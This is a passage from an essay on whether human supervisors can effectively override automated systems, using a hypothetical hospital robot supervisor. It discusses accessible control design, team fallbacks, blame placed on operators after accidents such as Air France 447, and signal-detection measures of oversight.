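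A more serious objection is that the hospital could comply by taking Marta off the rota. Every remaining supervisor would then have adequate control, and the average would rise to 99%, although nobody had improved the headset.

Selecting operators can be legitimate, because patients haven't agreed to bear the risk of a supervisor who can't stop a robot, and airline passengers haven't agreed to bear a similar risk from a pilot. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want designers to find out whether drivers are able and motivated to take over from an automated system when asked. They suggest new training and licensing to deal with any gaps, and licensing is useful partly because it excludes some people.

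But selection should test only the abilities that the job itself requires. Marta's job is to notice danger and stop the robots, and she needs clear speech only because the hospital chose a headset. The hospital should therefore give her a button, test her with it and reassign her only if she still can't stop the robots in time. EU employment law similarly requires reasonable accommodation first.

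Adding a button also addresses the argument for using the average. If Marta used the button and everyone else kept the headset, the average would be almost 99% and every supervisor would be above 95%. The two standards conflict only if the hospital requires everyone to use the same control.

Selecting operators for their ability to override a machine makes much less sense when the operator is also the person the machine serves. A company could protect a wheelchair user from a robotic arm by refusing to supply it, but then the user couldn't eat or drink alone. Users may also reasonably accept a risk to themselves that an employer shouldn't impose on patients.

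### A guaranteed minimum and equal performance

With the button, 96% of Marta's stops succeed, compared with 99% of her colleagues'. Everyone has adequate control, but her stops still fail four times as often as theirs. A guaranteed minimum permits this difference, whereas a standard of equal performance doesn't.

Equality is a poor target on its own because the hospital could achieve it by making everyone use the button. Her colleagues' failure rate would rise from 1% to 4%, and nobody would be safer. A minimum standard of reliability avoids this problem, but it has to be high enough for the harm at stake. A 4% failure rate may be tolerable for a slow laundry cart that also has a bumper, but it would be far too high for a machine that could kill someone each time a stop failed.

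Gaps between operators still matter to the people involved, even when everyone meets the minimum. A manager who sees only the number of failed stops might decide that Marta is a worse supervisor and promote someone else. If a better button would cost little, the hospital has a good reason to buy one even though she already meets the minimum.

### Fitting the system to the operator

Ability-based design, an approach from accessibility research, supports trying other controls before excluding people. Its designers begin with what a person can do and adapt the system to it. Wobbrock and colleagues use the term "ability assumptions" for what designers assume users can do. They give the example of a wall-mounted screen at the University of Washington with instructions to "just touch the screen". To do that, a person has to read the instructions, raise an arm, extend a finger, see the target, hit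 it accurately and lift the finger without sliding.

One of their principles is that designers should respond to poor usability by changing the system rather than the users. The system could adapt automatically, let users configure it or come in several designs for people with different abilities. The hospital could use a recogniser trained on Marta's voice, offer a choice of stop words or add a button.

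The program SUPPLE shows how much it can help to generate a custom interface for each person. It measured how people pointed, clicked, dragged and chose items from lists, then predicted which layout each person could operate fastest, without any information about their diagnosis. People with muscular dystrophy got small targets close together, which suited slow, short movements, while people with cerebral palsy got large, widely spaced targets that suited faster but less accurate ones.

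In a 2008 study of people with motor impairments, these interfaces were 26% faster and 73% more accurate than the manufacturers' standard ones. They closed more than 60% of the performance gap between people with and without motor impairments. Even a good custom interface may not make everyone equally fast, so the remaining gap is a reason to guarantee a minimum level of performance rather than require equal performance. The study measured ordinary software use, though, so it can't show how quickly anyone could stop a machine.

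An apparent limit on what a person can do may be a limit of the current design. When touchscreen phones spread in 2007, many people assumed blind users would never be able to use them. In 2008 a prototype called Slide Rule let blind people use them with gestures and spoken feedback, and Apple's VoiceOver screen reader now has similar gestures. An employer who had tested blind applicants on the phones of 2007 would have wrongly concluded that they couldn't do a job that involved using one.

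Abilities also change with the situation. In one of the group's experiments, walking made people 18% slower on a phone with a fixed interface, but didn't slow them down when the text and buttons grew larger as they walked. Marta's colleagues could lose much of their advantage if they had laryngitis, wore a mask or had to shout over an alarm, so the button might help them too.

If software rearranges the screen to suit each supervisor, a colleague who rushes over to help may not find the stop button. The main stop control should probably stay in one place, with personal alternatives added. Designers also need to measure what each person can do, and how to do this is less settled than the name "ability-based design" suggests. *Characterizing “Motor Ability” for Ability-Based Design* (2024) calls the concept of ability "surprisingly elusive" and reviews ways of quantifying it.

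### Adequate for the team

The hospital could instead judge the supervisor and the fallbacks together. Suppose Marta keeps the headset, but a colleague at another desk watches the same cameras and catches 90% of the stops that the recogniser misses. The recogniser and the colleague together would then catch 96% of stops on Marta's shifts and 99.9% on everyone else's.

This standard is realistic because organisations seldom rely on one person for safety, since anyone can faint, lose their voice or look away. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue that effective oversight may often require several people at different levels. An operator might correct individual outputs, while a developer watches for longer-term problems and a compliance officer enforces the rules. A team standard also lets Marta use her judgement and experience in a job she couldn't do safely alone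 with this headset.

The main objection is that the fallback may often be unavailable in practice. If the colleague is away from the desk half the time, the success rate on Marta's shifts falls from 96% to 78%, while the rate on the other supervisors' shifts falls only from 99.9% to about 99.5%. A hospital that cut the second post to save money could therefore leave 19 supervisors with adequate control and remove it from the one who needed the fallback.

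Even having a second person present may not help. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how this happened on Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. After ice blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, one pilot pulled his control stick back while the other pushed his forward. The sticks gave no physical feedback about each other's movements, and neither pilot knew what the other was doing.

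Shared duties can also leave each person expecting the other to act. Gaube and colleagues could look for this problem before an accident by applying their framework to an invented or planned oversight arrangement. In their hiring example, they identified a risk that responsibility would be diffused between two designated overseers, and recommended clearer roles.

The theories are of limited help with teams. Sterz and colleagues allow several people to share responsibility, but for simplicity they leave out the responsibility of the group as a whole. Wobbrock and colleagues treat the abilities of pairs and teams as an open question.

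A reasonable compromise is to require every supervisor's shift to meet a minimum standard, and to count a fallback only if it is available during that shift. Marta's shift would meet the standard if she had the button or a colleague who stays at the desk, but not if the colleague is often elsewhere. Among the designs that meet this standard, the hospital could choose the one with the fewest failures on average.

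### Blame for an override that the interface prevented

Suppose Marta says "stop" in time, but the recogniser misses it and a robot injures a patient. The software logs only the commands it recognises, so the record shows no attempt to stop the robot. An investigator could easily conclude that she wasn't paying attention.

When an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame even if they had very little control over what happened. Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology.

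One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank. Because that tank stayed full, they misjudged the level and shut off pumps that the plant needed. Elish acknowledges that the operators made the accident worse, but early news coverage focused on their errors much more than on the design of the control room.

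The stall warning on flight 447 was similarly misleading. When the nose rose too far, the computer treated the sensor reading as invalid and the warning stopped. Each time a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. A pilot could easily have concluded that the correction was making things worse.

Certification can add to the problem. According to Elish, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the pilot then can't regain control, the certified part hasn't failed, so only the pilot is left to blame. A standard based on averages could likewise make Marta look like the cause of the accident, because the hospital could cite the 97% success rate as proof that the headset works.

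Under the four conditions, however, Marta lacked causal power, so she wasn't morally responsible for stopping the robot even though her job description assigned her the task. She might bear some responsibility if she had known that the headset often missed her voice and told nobody, because she would have failed in the duty to check that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe. But the hospital's share would be larger if it had never let her test the headset, or if she had good reason to think that reporting the problem would lose her the job.

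Blame doesn't always fall on the operator. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses because of a software error, and the press blamed the computer. Elish notes that months of investigation had established the fault by the time the accidents became public. It is therefore very important to have evidence in the first days. If the hospital kept the headset's audio for a short time, an investigator could hear whether Marta had tried to stop the robot.

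### Measuring effectiveness in recent research

The framework by Gaube and colleagues came out of a 2025 seminar of specialists in computing, psychology, philosophy and law. It assesses oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. This is a sensible overall aim, but a single figure for the hospital would hide Marta's shifts, as the 97% average does.

The framework also breaks oversight into parts that a researcher could measure for each person. Most of these parts resemble the steps of an override, but the framework separates noticing a sign of trouble from interpreting it correctly.

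Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, which measures separately how well someone can tell a fault from normal behaviour and how readily they act. The usual measure of the first is d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of real faults in which the person intervenes and F is the share of normal cases in which they intervene by mistake. The function z converts each share into a position on a normal curve, measured in standard deviations.

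Suppose two overseers each intervene in 70% of real faults, but the first also intervenes in 5% of normal cases and the second in 30%. Their d′ scores, which measure how well they distinguish faults from normal cases, are about 2.2 and 1.0. Under the standard assumptions of signal detection theory, the first could catch 86% of faults by intervening more readily, but would also raise false alarms to 14%. The second already intervenes fairly readily and may need a clearer display. Both miss 30% of faults, so their miss rates alone would not show that they need different help.

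Gaube and colleagues don't report such results for individual overseers. They developed a template for describing who oversees a system and how, then applied it to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. They model people as "roles not individuals", mainly because one person can have several roles. They call for better ways to evaluate oversight and note that it is difficult to test whether oversight meets legal requirements.

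In *Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs*, Jerry, Moreno and Martínez (2026) pay more attention to differences between people. Their system writes medication instructions for patients, including those with cognitive disabilities or low vision. Automated checks send doubtful text to human reviewers before a patient sees it. Jerry and colleagues argue that "diverse reviewers" can do this work only if they receive accessible information in plain language.

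The paper proposes monitoring errors separately for different groups of patients, which could reveal that the instructions are often unclear for people with low vision. It doesn't propose the same breakdown for reviewers, and it reports no user study. The breakdown would be fairly simple to add, since the system already records each review. Researchers could plant errors, as in airport X-ray screening, and compare reviewers who use a screen reader or simplified wording with those who don't.

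The template by Gaube and colleagues has a place to list the abilities overseers need. An employer could add each person's test results, the control they used and the fallback available on their shift. If the hospital had done this, it would have found out about Marta's 60% before her first shift alone.
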